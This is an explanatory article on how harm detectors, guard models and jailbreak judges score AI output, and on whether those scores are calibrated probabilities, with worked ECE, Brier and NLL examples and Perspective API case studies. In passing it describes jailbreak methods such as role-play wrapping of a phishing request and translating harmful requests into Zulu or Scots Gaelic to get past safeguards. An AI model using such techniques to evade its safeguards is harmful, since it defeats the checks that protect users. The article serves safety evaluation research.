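# Are harm detectors and model judges calibrated, and does it matter for safety conclusions?

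## What are harm detectors and model judges, and what are their scores used for?

A harm detector is an automated system that scores or labels text as harmful. Publishers and online platforms used early ones to moderate comments. Developers of large language models now use them to block harmful text while a chatbot is running, and researchers use them to measure how often a model produces such text.

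Safety testing needs software because of its scale. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 test prompts in each language it supports, and paying experts to read that many answers for every new model would be expensive. A detector classifies the answers instead, and its counts are used for published figures such as the toxicity rate and the attack success rate. The attack success rate comes from tests with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards and obtain what it would normally refuse.

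### Three kinds of detector

A *toxicity classifier* is a model trained to score text for rude, abusive or hateful language. The best-known one is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also scores narrower attributes, such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw designed it for comment sections, but language-model researchers adopted it too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to help evaluate language models, and another 29 used it to filter training text. The service runs until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition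 Period*, but published results that rely on it will remain in the literature.

A *guard model* is a language model fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower set of examples) to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built one from the small open model Llama 2 7B. They trained it on about three quarters of 13,997 prompts and responses that an in-house team of testers had labelled. Llama Guard receives the conversation and a written policy, which lists numbered categories of forbidden content with a short description of each, so a developer can change the policy by editing the text. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it also lists the categories that the text violates.

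A *model judge* decides whether a response counts as harmful in an evaluation. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, is a common choice. It takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and returns yes or no for whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Other judges are general chat models that follow a written rubric. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a toxicity classifier is a poor substitute for either, because a response can be abusive without answering the harmful request, or can give a dangerous answer politely.

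The same model can serve as a guard model or a judge. Llama Guard, for example, is a guard model when it screens a chatbot's messages and a judge when a researcher uses it to compute an attack success rate.

### Where the number comes from

A toxicity classifier takes in text and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment gets a toxicity score of 0.9. The score looks like a probability, but being between 0 and 1 doesn't make it one.

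Guard models and most judges are language models, and a language model has no dial marked "harm". It writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a number, the *logit*, for every token it could write next. Larger logits mean more probable tokens. To get a harm score, researchers look at the position where the verdict belongs, take the logits of the two verdict words and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use this rule, which for two labels comes to

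$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

where $z$ is a logit. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20, and everything else in its vocabulary the remaining 0.20. The rescaled score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The rescaling makes the two numbers sum to one, and it also discards information: a model that put 0.006 on "unsafe" and 0.002 on "safe" would get 0.75 as well, although it was almost certainly about to write something else.

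The score also depends on which token it is read from. Llama Guard's verdict is its first token, so Inan and colleagues read the score there. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a guard system with an adjustable threshold, notes that this fails for a model whose answer opens with a tag such as "Safety:", because the first token then doesn't contain the verdict.

Another option, called *verbalised confidence*, is to ask the model how confident it is and use the figure it writes, such as "90%". Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies of this method. It doesn't require access to logits, which many commercial models do not expose, but the figure is itself only generated text.

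Rubric grades work differently again. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask a judge whether the response refuses (0 or 1), how convincing it is (1 to 5) and how specific it is (1 to 5). The prompt tells the judge to pick the higher grade when in doubt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the combined score as

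$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

with $r$ for refusal, $s$ for specificity and $c$ for convincingness. A response that does not refuse and gets a 4 and a 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. Any refusal scores zero. The result lies between 0 and 1, just like a token probability, but it is a grade for how good the harmful answer is. Nobody should expect 62.5% of the responses with that score to be harmful.

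Some detectors don't return a probability. Microsoft's Azure content-safety service returns whole-number severity levels from 0 to 6. Four of the six jailbreak judges that Mu compared return only a yes or a no.

### From one response to a published rate

MLCommons has documented every step from prompt to published rate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by jailbreaks. In a hypothetical case, a tester starts with a request for a phishing email and wraps it in a role-play.

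The first possible error is in the prompt, because a request labeled harmful may not be. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had categorized as forbidden political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be plainly fine for two. A judge that checks only for compliance will count answers to those two as successful attacks, even though the model did nothing wrong.

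The model then responds, usually by sampling its words at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. Suppose this response opens with "I can't condone fraud" but then supplies a complete, usable email.

The MLCommons evaluator first checks the text for a refusal, then looks for encodings or odd formats and tries to undo them. A clear refusal automatically gets the lowest grades. If the refusal check relies too heavily on the opening sentence, the evaluator never properly assesses the phishing email. Decoding can also fail. Maple and colleagues dropped one attack from their results after they found a limitation in the evaluator.

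The evaluator then assigns two grades from 0 to 2. *Legitimization* measures how much the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* measures how much it helps someone carry out the act. The example deserves a 0 for legitimization, because it condemns fraud, and a 2 for enablement.

A threshold turns the grades into a verdict. For nine of the benchmark's eleven hazard categories, a response is violating if either grade is 2. The example is therefore violating, but it would not have been if the evaluator had considered the email common knowledge and given it a 1 for enablement. For detectors with a continuous score, somebody has to choose a cut-off, such as 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues count a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 as a success. JADES, another judge in Mu's comparison, uses 0.25 on its own scale.

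Last, someone adds up the verdicts. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge says the attacked model produced harmful content. The "or" in that definition matters a good deal. Maple and colleagues count responses:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{responses under attack judged violating}}{\text{responses under attack evaluated}}$$

Many jailbreak papers count requests instead. They allow up to $K$ attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests, succeeding exactly once on 25 of them and never on the rest. The same verdicts then give a success rate of 5% by attempts and 50% by requests. Nguyen and colleagues show that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$,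 that chance reaches about 60% after ninety attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that rates counted differently measure different things, however accurate the judge is.

Even with the counting rule fixed, the choice of judge can largely determine the measured success rate of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests and three models. One of their judges searches for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model applying the StrongREJECT rubric counted 4 (2.7%). The gap alone doesn't prove which judge is wrong, since the two define success differently. But Nguyen and colleagues also read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request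 back into English, which no reasonable definition of harm covers.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Measuring how often a detector errs requires labels to treat as the truth. In practice, these labels come from people, who also make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write $J$ for the judge that an evaluation actually uses and $s$ for the ideal criterion that the judge stands in for. Human labels are an attempt to apply $s$.

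*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety method for models that take audio input, includes a convenient set of counts. Annotators labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the model judge's labels or knowing which model had produced each response. A table of this sort is called a *confusion matrix*:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: safe** | 271 | 43 | 314 |
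| **People: unsafe** | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| **Total** | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The 183 harmful responses that the judge flagged are *true positives*, and the 271 harmless ones that it passed are *true negatives*. The 43 false alarms are *false positives*. The 3 harmful responses that it missed are *false negatives*. Four rates follow from these cells:

- *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful items that the detector flags: 183/186, or 98.4%.
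- *Specificity* is the share of truly harmless items that the detector passes: 271/314, or 86.3%. The remaining 13.7% is the false positive rate.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 183/226, or 81.0%.
- *Prevalence* is the true share of harmful items in the set: 186/500, or 37.2%.

The judge flagged 226 of the 500 responses, so a rate computed from its verdicts would be 45.2% where the people found 37.2%. (The sample deliberately mixes models, defences and attacks, so neither figure describes any one system.)

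Precision is the rate most likely to mislead, because it depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, scored 1,000 responses from a safer model, of which only 50 were harmful, it would flag about 49 of those and about 130 of the 950 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 81% to 27%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead here, because a detector that passed everything would be 95% accurate on the same 1,000 responses.

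Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity, for both modes. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to chatbots, the largest version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety dataset, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, so the best threshold depends on whose labels the detector has to match.

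### Two meanings of "calibration"

Researchers in this field use "calibration" in two senses. In statistics and machine learning, scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. Liu and colleagues use this sense, and measures such as the expected calibration error and the Brier score are based on it.

In its other use, "calibration" means comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels. Under the heading "Calibration against human labels", *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports the precision and recall of four judges' verdicts. Maple and colleagues describe a "calibration" in which they compared candidate evaluators with 859 human-labelled responses and picked the best ensemble. Their evaluator returns a verdict with no confidence score, so it could not be calibrated in the statistical sense.

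A guard model can give correct verdicts even when its scores are badly calibrated. For example, it might score every harmful response 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4. With a cut-off at 0.5, all its verdicts are right, but its scores are badly calibrated because all of the items scored 0.6 are harmful, not 60% of them. From here on, "calibration" means only the match between scores and frequencies, and "validation" means checking a judge's verdicts against human labels.

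## What does it mean for a harm score to be calibrated, and how is that measured?

Let $S$ be the score that a detector gives a response, and let $Y$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The detector is calibrated if, for every score $s$ that it produces,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

A harm score is calibrated if, among all responses given the same score, the fraction that are harmful equals that score. For example, one in twenty of the responses that a calibrated detector scores at 0.95 is harmless, so a single harmless response with that score doesn't show that the detector is miscalibrated. A single response can show this only if it is harmful and scored exactly 0, or harmless and scored exactly 1.

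Calibration is a weaker requirement than it looks, because it only compares each score with the share of harmful responses among those given that score. Suppose a detector gives 0.5 to a thousand responses, and any reader could see at once which 500 of them are dangerous. The detector is still calibrated, even though its scores don't separate the dangerous responses from the safe ones.

The definition also doesn't specify which responses the probability covers. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) calls this the reference distribution and notes that a classifier can be calibrated with respect to one and miscalibrated with respect to another. For a harm detector, the reference distribution changes with the prompts, the model under attack and the people who label the responses. A claim that a detector is calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies the data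 and who labeled it.

To compare the usual measures, suppose a detector scores twenty responses that people have also labelled. Ten responses get a score of 0.95, and seven of those are harmful. The other ten get 0.10, and one is harmful.

### Reliability diagrams

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share of harmful responses against the score. If a detector produces only a few distinct scores, each score can have its own point. Most detectors produce a continuous range, so hardly any two responses share a score, and researchers first group the responses into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin they compute the average score and the share of harmful responses. In the example, only two of the ten bins contain anything:

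| Bin | Responses | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The average score goes on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful cases on the vertical axis. For a calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. Scores overstate harm where the points fall below the diagonal and understate it where they fall above. Here the points for low scores are on the diagonal, and those for high scores are well below it.

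*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many items each bin holds. A point based on three responses looks the same as one based on three thousand. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation report on a detector for attacks on language models, includes a histogram of the counts under its diagram.

The fraction of harmful responses in a small bin also varies by chance. If the score of 0.95 were correct, a group of ten would contain seven or fewer harmful responses only about 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.25. The perfect match in the low bin is much weaker evidence, because even if the true rate there were 30%, a group of ten would contain at most one harmful response about 15% of the time. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) recommends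 drawing a band around the diagonal to show how far the points would stray by chance if the scores were calibrated.

### From the diagram to a number

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of responses, $\bar{s}_b$ is the average score in the bin, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of its responses that are harmful. For the twenty responses, ECE is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.125. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.25 here.

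The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Each harmful response with a score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, and each harmless response with that score adds 0.9025. The harmful response with a score of 0.10 adds 0.81, and the nine harmless responses with that score add 0.01 each. The total is 3.625, and dividing it by the 20 responses gives a Brier score of 0.181. The three harmless responses that scored 0.95 account for about three quarters of the total.

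Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. If a response is harmful with probability $q$, the expected penalty for a score of $s$ is $q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2$, which is smallest when $s = q$.

The Brier score also splits into three parts, in a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

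where $\bar{y}$ is the share of harmful responses in the whole set, 8/20 or 0.40.

*Reliability* measures miscalibration. Like ECE it uses the gaps between points and diagonal, but squares them. In the example it is ½ × 0.25² = 0.031. (The name is confusing, since a high value is bad.)

*Resolution* measures how much the detector separates the responses into groups with different rates of harm. The two groups' rates, 0.70 and 0.10, are each 0.30 away from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.30² = 0.090. The formula subtracts resolution because more separation lowers the Brier score.

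*Uncertainty* depends only on the labels and is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240. The three parts give 0.031 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.181.

The split is exact here because all the scores in a bin are the same. For continuous scores it is only approximate, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain. They instead fit the best non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies, which chooses the bins automatically, and then measure how much the Brier score would improve if the fitted values replaced the original scores.

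Another proper scoring rule is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), also called log loss or cross-entropy:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

The NLL for the twenty responses is 0.630. NLL differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. If the high scores were 0.999 instead of 0.95, the Brier score would rise only from 0.181 to 0.195, but NLL would almost double, to 1.20. A single harmful response with a score of exactly 0 makes NLL infinite.

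A Brier score of 0.181 or an NLL of 0.630 is hard to interpret alone. Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing each score by that of a detector that ignores the text and always outputs the overall rate. On the example, that detector would get a Brier score of 0.240 and an NLL of 0.673, so the normalised values are 0.76 and 0.94. A value above 1 means the detector does worse than one that ignores the text.

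### Calibration and discrimination come apart

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example detector gets 0.81.

For comparison, two other imaginary detectors score the same twenty responses. One gives every response 0.40. The other, from the previous section, gives every harmful response 0.60 and every harmless one 0.40.

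| Detector | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| The example: 0.95 or 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.630 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 if harmful, 0.40 if harmless | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 1.00 |

The constant detector is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it puts every response in one group and so has zero resolution. The detector in the bottom row ranks the responses perfectly but has by far the worst ECE. ECE puts the three detectors in the opposite order to the other measures.

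Ferrer and Ramos argue against using ECE as a measure of quality. They argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for scores to be useful, and that when papers report ECE next to accuracy, readers can't tell which detector is better if one has the better ECE and another has the better accuracy. A proper scoring rule includes both aspects in a single number.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard on 1,050 prompts, half of which were prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions). It ranked the prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.968, but its ECE was 0.474 and its Brier score was 0.464. Always answering 0.5 would have given a better Brier score, 0.25, so the scores were useful for sorting prompts but not as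 probabilities.

### How the measures mislead

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose ten responses score 0.82 and all are harmful, while another ten score 0.98 and eight are harmful. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall into different bins, each with a gap of 0.18 between the average score and the share harmful, so ECE is 0.18. With five, both groups fall into the same bin, where the average score and the share harmful are both 0.90, so ECE is zero. Reliability diagrams also depend on the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got drastically different diagrams.

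Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of items instead of bins of equal width. This avoids nearly empty bins, which are common when most scores are close to 0 or 1. The choice doesn't always change the result much. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and computed ECE both ways with ten bins. The values differed by no more than 0.003, and the order of the models stayed the same.

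A small sample inflates ECE because ECE adds absolute gaps, which keeps random errors in different bins from cancelling out. If a perfectly calibrated detector gives ten responses a score of 0.5, the harmful share will differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 on average, which is as large as the ECE in the worked example. With a hundred responses, the expected difference is still 0.04. Hu pooled the benchmarks before computing ECE partly for this reason.

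The problem affects some published comparisons of guard models. Liu and colleagues compared ECE across the outputs of ten chat models, using between 33 and 69 responses from each. If a guard model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 33 responses has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences in ECE between those subsets could easily be noise. Binning also affects the reliability component of the Brier score, though not the score itself, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that the resulting biases matter less in larger datasets.

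Another source of confusion is that many papers measure confidence in the verdict and not the probability of harm. Guo and colleagues define calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence in it. Liu and colleagues use this version. With two labels, the confidence is $s$ if the verdict is "unsafe" and $1 - s$ if it is "safe", so it never falls below 0.5. A harm score of 0.10 becomes a confidence of 0.90 that the response is safe.

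For the twenty responses, both versions give an ECE of 0.125, but the two can differ. Suppose instead that ten responses have a score of 0.90 and eight of them are harmful, while the other ten have a score of 0.10 and none are harmful. All twenty verdicts now have a confidence of 0.90, and eighteen are right, so the ECE for verdicts is zero. The harm scores, however, are too high by 0.10 in both groups, so their ECE is 0.10. Their average is 0.50, although only 40% of the responses are harmful, so someone who uses the average to estimate the rate of harm gets an estimate that is a quarter too high. The ECE for verdicts does not show this error because it combines overconfident "unsafe" verdicts with underconfident "safe" ones, and the two errors cancel.

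A single average can also hide which kind of mistake a detector makes. Of the five models Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but it misses 54% of the harmful items. A detector that is often wrong can still get a low ECE if it isn't very confident. Llama-3.1-8B makes the opposite mistake, flagging 85% of the harmless items. When Hu computed ECE separately for each true label, Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones.

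Those separate figures don't measure calibration in the strict sense. A detector that gave the two groups in the worked example scores of 0.70 and 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated. But its ECE for verdicts on the eight harmful responses alone would be 0.375, because knowing the true label changes what the right probability is. Hu's split shows the direction of errors, but the false positive rate and the miss rate give the same information more plainly.

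Finally, there is the make-up of the test set. Hu used about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so that a model couldn't look good by flagging everything. That is sensible for comparing error rates, but calibration doesn't carry over from a balanced set to real traffic. If the detector treats harmful and harmless items just as before and only the prevalence changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then the odds of harm at every score change by the same factor:

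$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a set where half the responses are harmful, a response that scores 0.80 has 4 to 1 odds of being harmful. If only 5% of real responses are harmful, the odds at that score fall to about 0.21 to 1, so only 17% of the responses with that score are harmful.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured this effect in 30 medical image tasks. They developed classifiers with balanced test data, then applied them to sets in which the largest class was up to ten times as common as the smallest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks, although they differ greatly from medical images. An attack that also changes what harmful responses look like could increase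 the error further.

The share of harmful items varies a lot across common safety datasets. In those that Liu and colleagues used, it ranges from 13% in ToxicChat to 100% in SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts. On a set with only harmful items, a detector that always answers "unsafe" with full confidence has an ECE of zero. AUROC cannot be computed on such a set without harmless items to compare with the harmful ones.

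### Choosing a measure

The Brier score or NLL is a better guide than ECE for choosing between detectors when the scores need to work as probabilities. Choosing by ECE could lead to picking the detector that always outputs 0.40. Ferrer and Ramos would use calibration measures only during development, to help show whether a detector needs recalibration.

That advice seems too strict for a researcher who has to use a commercial service as it is and wants to estimate a toxicity rate by averaging its scores. The twenty scores in the example average 0.525, while 40% of the responses are harmful. The researcher needs to know about that gap, which a Brier score alone would not show.

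Attack success rates usually come from verdicts, for which the relevant measures are sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off in use. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 7/8 and a specificity of 9/12. Changing 0.95 to 0.70 would fix the calibration without changing either figure. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) likewise tracks error rates at the old cut-off for detectors that stay fixed while the underlying model changes, and states that this is not probability calibration.

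Calibration matters if someone uses the score itself to set the cut-off. With calibrated scores, passing only responses that score below 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of what gets through is harmful. Messoudi and Mansar show that a low average calibration error doesn't give the same guarantee, because the error can be concentrated in the responses that pass. If a tenth of the responses fall below the cut-off, an average error of 0.02 over the whole set could mean an average error of 0.20 among those that pass. In their experiments on six datasets, cut-offs chosen by trusting the scores exceeded the intended risk in roughly half of the cases with a measurable risk. Cut-offs chosen by a method that tested each one on labelled data exceeded it in 7.8% of those cases.

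If people will review the doubtful cases, how well confidence ranks the items matters most. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, which had the lower ECE. If confident mistakes are the main worry, it makes sense to count them directly. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the share of items that a guard model gets wrong with above 90% confidence. In the twenty-response example, the three false alarms make that share 15%.

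Research on guard models usually measures calibration with ECE. Liu and colleagues report it with F1, and *UniGuard* (2026) uses the same two as its main measures. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which estimates whether another guard's verdicts are right, uses ECE alongside accuracy and AUROC. Hu reports NLL as well as ECE. Brier scores are less common in this small group of papers, but Messoudi and Mansar, *ProbGuard* (2026) and *Gate AI* all report them, as does *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studies model judges outside harm detection.

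The Brier score can be computed from the same scores and labels as ECE, and reporting it can change how a result looks. In *Gate AI*, recalibration cut the detector's ECE by 80%, from 0.0081 to 0.0016, but cut its Brier score by only about 3%, from 0.0158 to 0.0153.

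## Can a toxicity score be read as a probability?

Jigsaw encouraged people to read Perspective API's scores as probabilities. The API's home page described the score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic", and the developer documentation said that a comment like "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic.

A model that accurately reproduces training labels like Jigsaw's predicts the share of readers who would call a comment toxic. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw showed each comment in one of its public datasets to between 3 and 10 people, and some comments to many more. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that the label was the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so a comment that 6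 out of 10 raters called toxic was labeled 0.6.

But Jigsaw normalised the model's raw output before the API returned it. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Jigsaw's 2017 documentation, report that the normalisation used a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Jigsaw never published the full method. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, describe it as isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from raw scores to observed frequencies. They understood its main purpose to be letting moderators keep 0.8 as a cut-off after Jigsaw updated the model.

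A toxicity score of 0.8 has two documented meanings. It could mean that 80% of readers would call the comment toxic, or that, in a set where half of all comments are toxic, 80% of the comments with that score are toxic. The percentage in the second meaning depends on which other comments are in the set.

Researchers often missed that a score calibrated on one dataset may not be calibrated on another. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how readily language models produce toxic text, argues that the score is a meaningful probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it with isotonic regression. Hartmann and colleagues call the same scores uncalibrated. Both descriptions are defensible, because the scores may well match the frequency of toxic comments in Jigsaw's balanced set and still be far off on any real collection of text.

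### What the half-toxic set does to a score

The rule from the previous section for a change in prevalence applies here, with Jigsaw's half-toxic set as the starting point. In a corpus where only a share $\pi$ of the comments are toxic, a score of $s$ corresponds to a probability of

$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

The meaning of a score changes quickly as toxic comments become rarer:

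| Score | Half toxic | 10% toxic | 5% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 68% | 50% | 16% |

A comment is more likely to be toxic than non-toxic only if its score is above $1-\pi$, which is 0.95 when 5% of comments are toxic. Some harms are much rarer. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses a prevalence of 0.29% for hateful tweets in one of its calculations. At that prevalence, a hate speech score of 0.8 with the same normalisation would mean about a 1% chance that a tweet is hateful.

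The average score can also misstate how much of a corpus is toxic. Suppose the scores are calibrated on the half-toxic set, so they average 0.5 there. If toxic comments average 0.8, harmless comments must average 0.2. In a corpus where 5% of comments are toxic, the average score is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. If the toxic share doubles to 10%, the average rises only to 0.26. Someone who reads average scores as toxicity rates would put the two rates at 23% and 26% instead of 5% and 10%.

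OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic, then averages the scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threat and insult into one "total toxicity" figure. The mean of probabilities for four different attributes isn't the probability of any particular event, though a lower average can still be a sign of less toxic text.

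The formula is valid only if the two sets differ only in prevalence. This is true when someone builds the balanced set by sampling comments by label, then applies the formula to the original corpus. Tweets or chatbot outputs may not resemble Jigsaw's set, so only human labels can show what their scores mean.

### What happened when people checked

Vidgen and colleagues collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They sampled 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores, 1,000 in total, and five trained annotators labeled them using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had roughly a 0.2 probability of being judged toxic by a majority of the annotators.

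If about a tenth of the tweets were toxic, the prevalence formula would turn 0.7 into 0.2, so the half-toxic normalisation could produce an error of this size by itself. Other differences may also have contributed. Election tweets differ from the Wikipedia and news-site comments in Jigsaw's training data, and Vidgen and colleagues' annotators may have been less likely than Jigsaw's raters to label the same text toxic.

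The same sample also tests the "8 out of 10 people" reading. The tweets were spread evenly over the scores, so their average score was about 0.5. If the reading were right, a typical reader would have called about 500 of them toxic. The five annotators each called between 12 and 103 toxic. They were all university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30, and a different group would surely have given different numbers, but it is unlikely that changing the annotators would close such a large gap.

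Perspective ranked these tweets much better than it estimated their probability of being toxic. Its AUROC was 0.899, but its Brier score on the tweets that Vidgen and colleagues held out from the fitting was 0.25, the same as a constant score of 0.5 would get. Recalibration cut the Brier score to 0.06. Part of that improvement was easy to get because so few of the tweets were toxic that any constant low score would also have had a low Brier score.

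*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found an error in the same direction with a different group of raters. The share of toxic comments rose steadily with the Perspective score, but harmless comments outnumbered toxic ones in every band except the highest, where the two were about equal.

The error also varies between kinds of text. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared Perspective's identity-attack score with the share of annotators who would label a text hate speech, using 100 examples for each of three slurs that some communities have reclaimed. The gaps differed by slur, so a single correction curve for all text would not remove all of them.

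### How researchers used the scores anyway

Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 18 critique Perspective, 83 test it, and 140 use it as a measurement tool. Of those 140, 50 study online discussion rather than language models.

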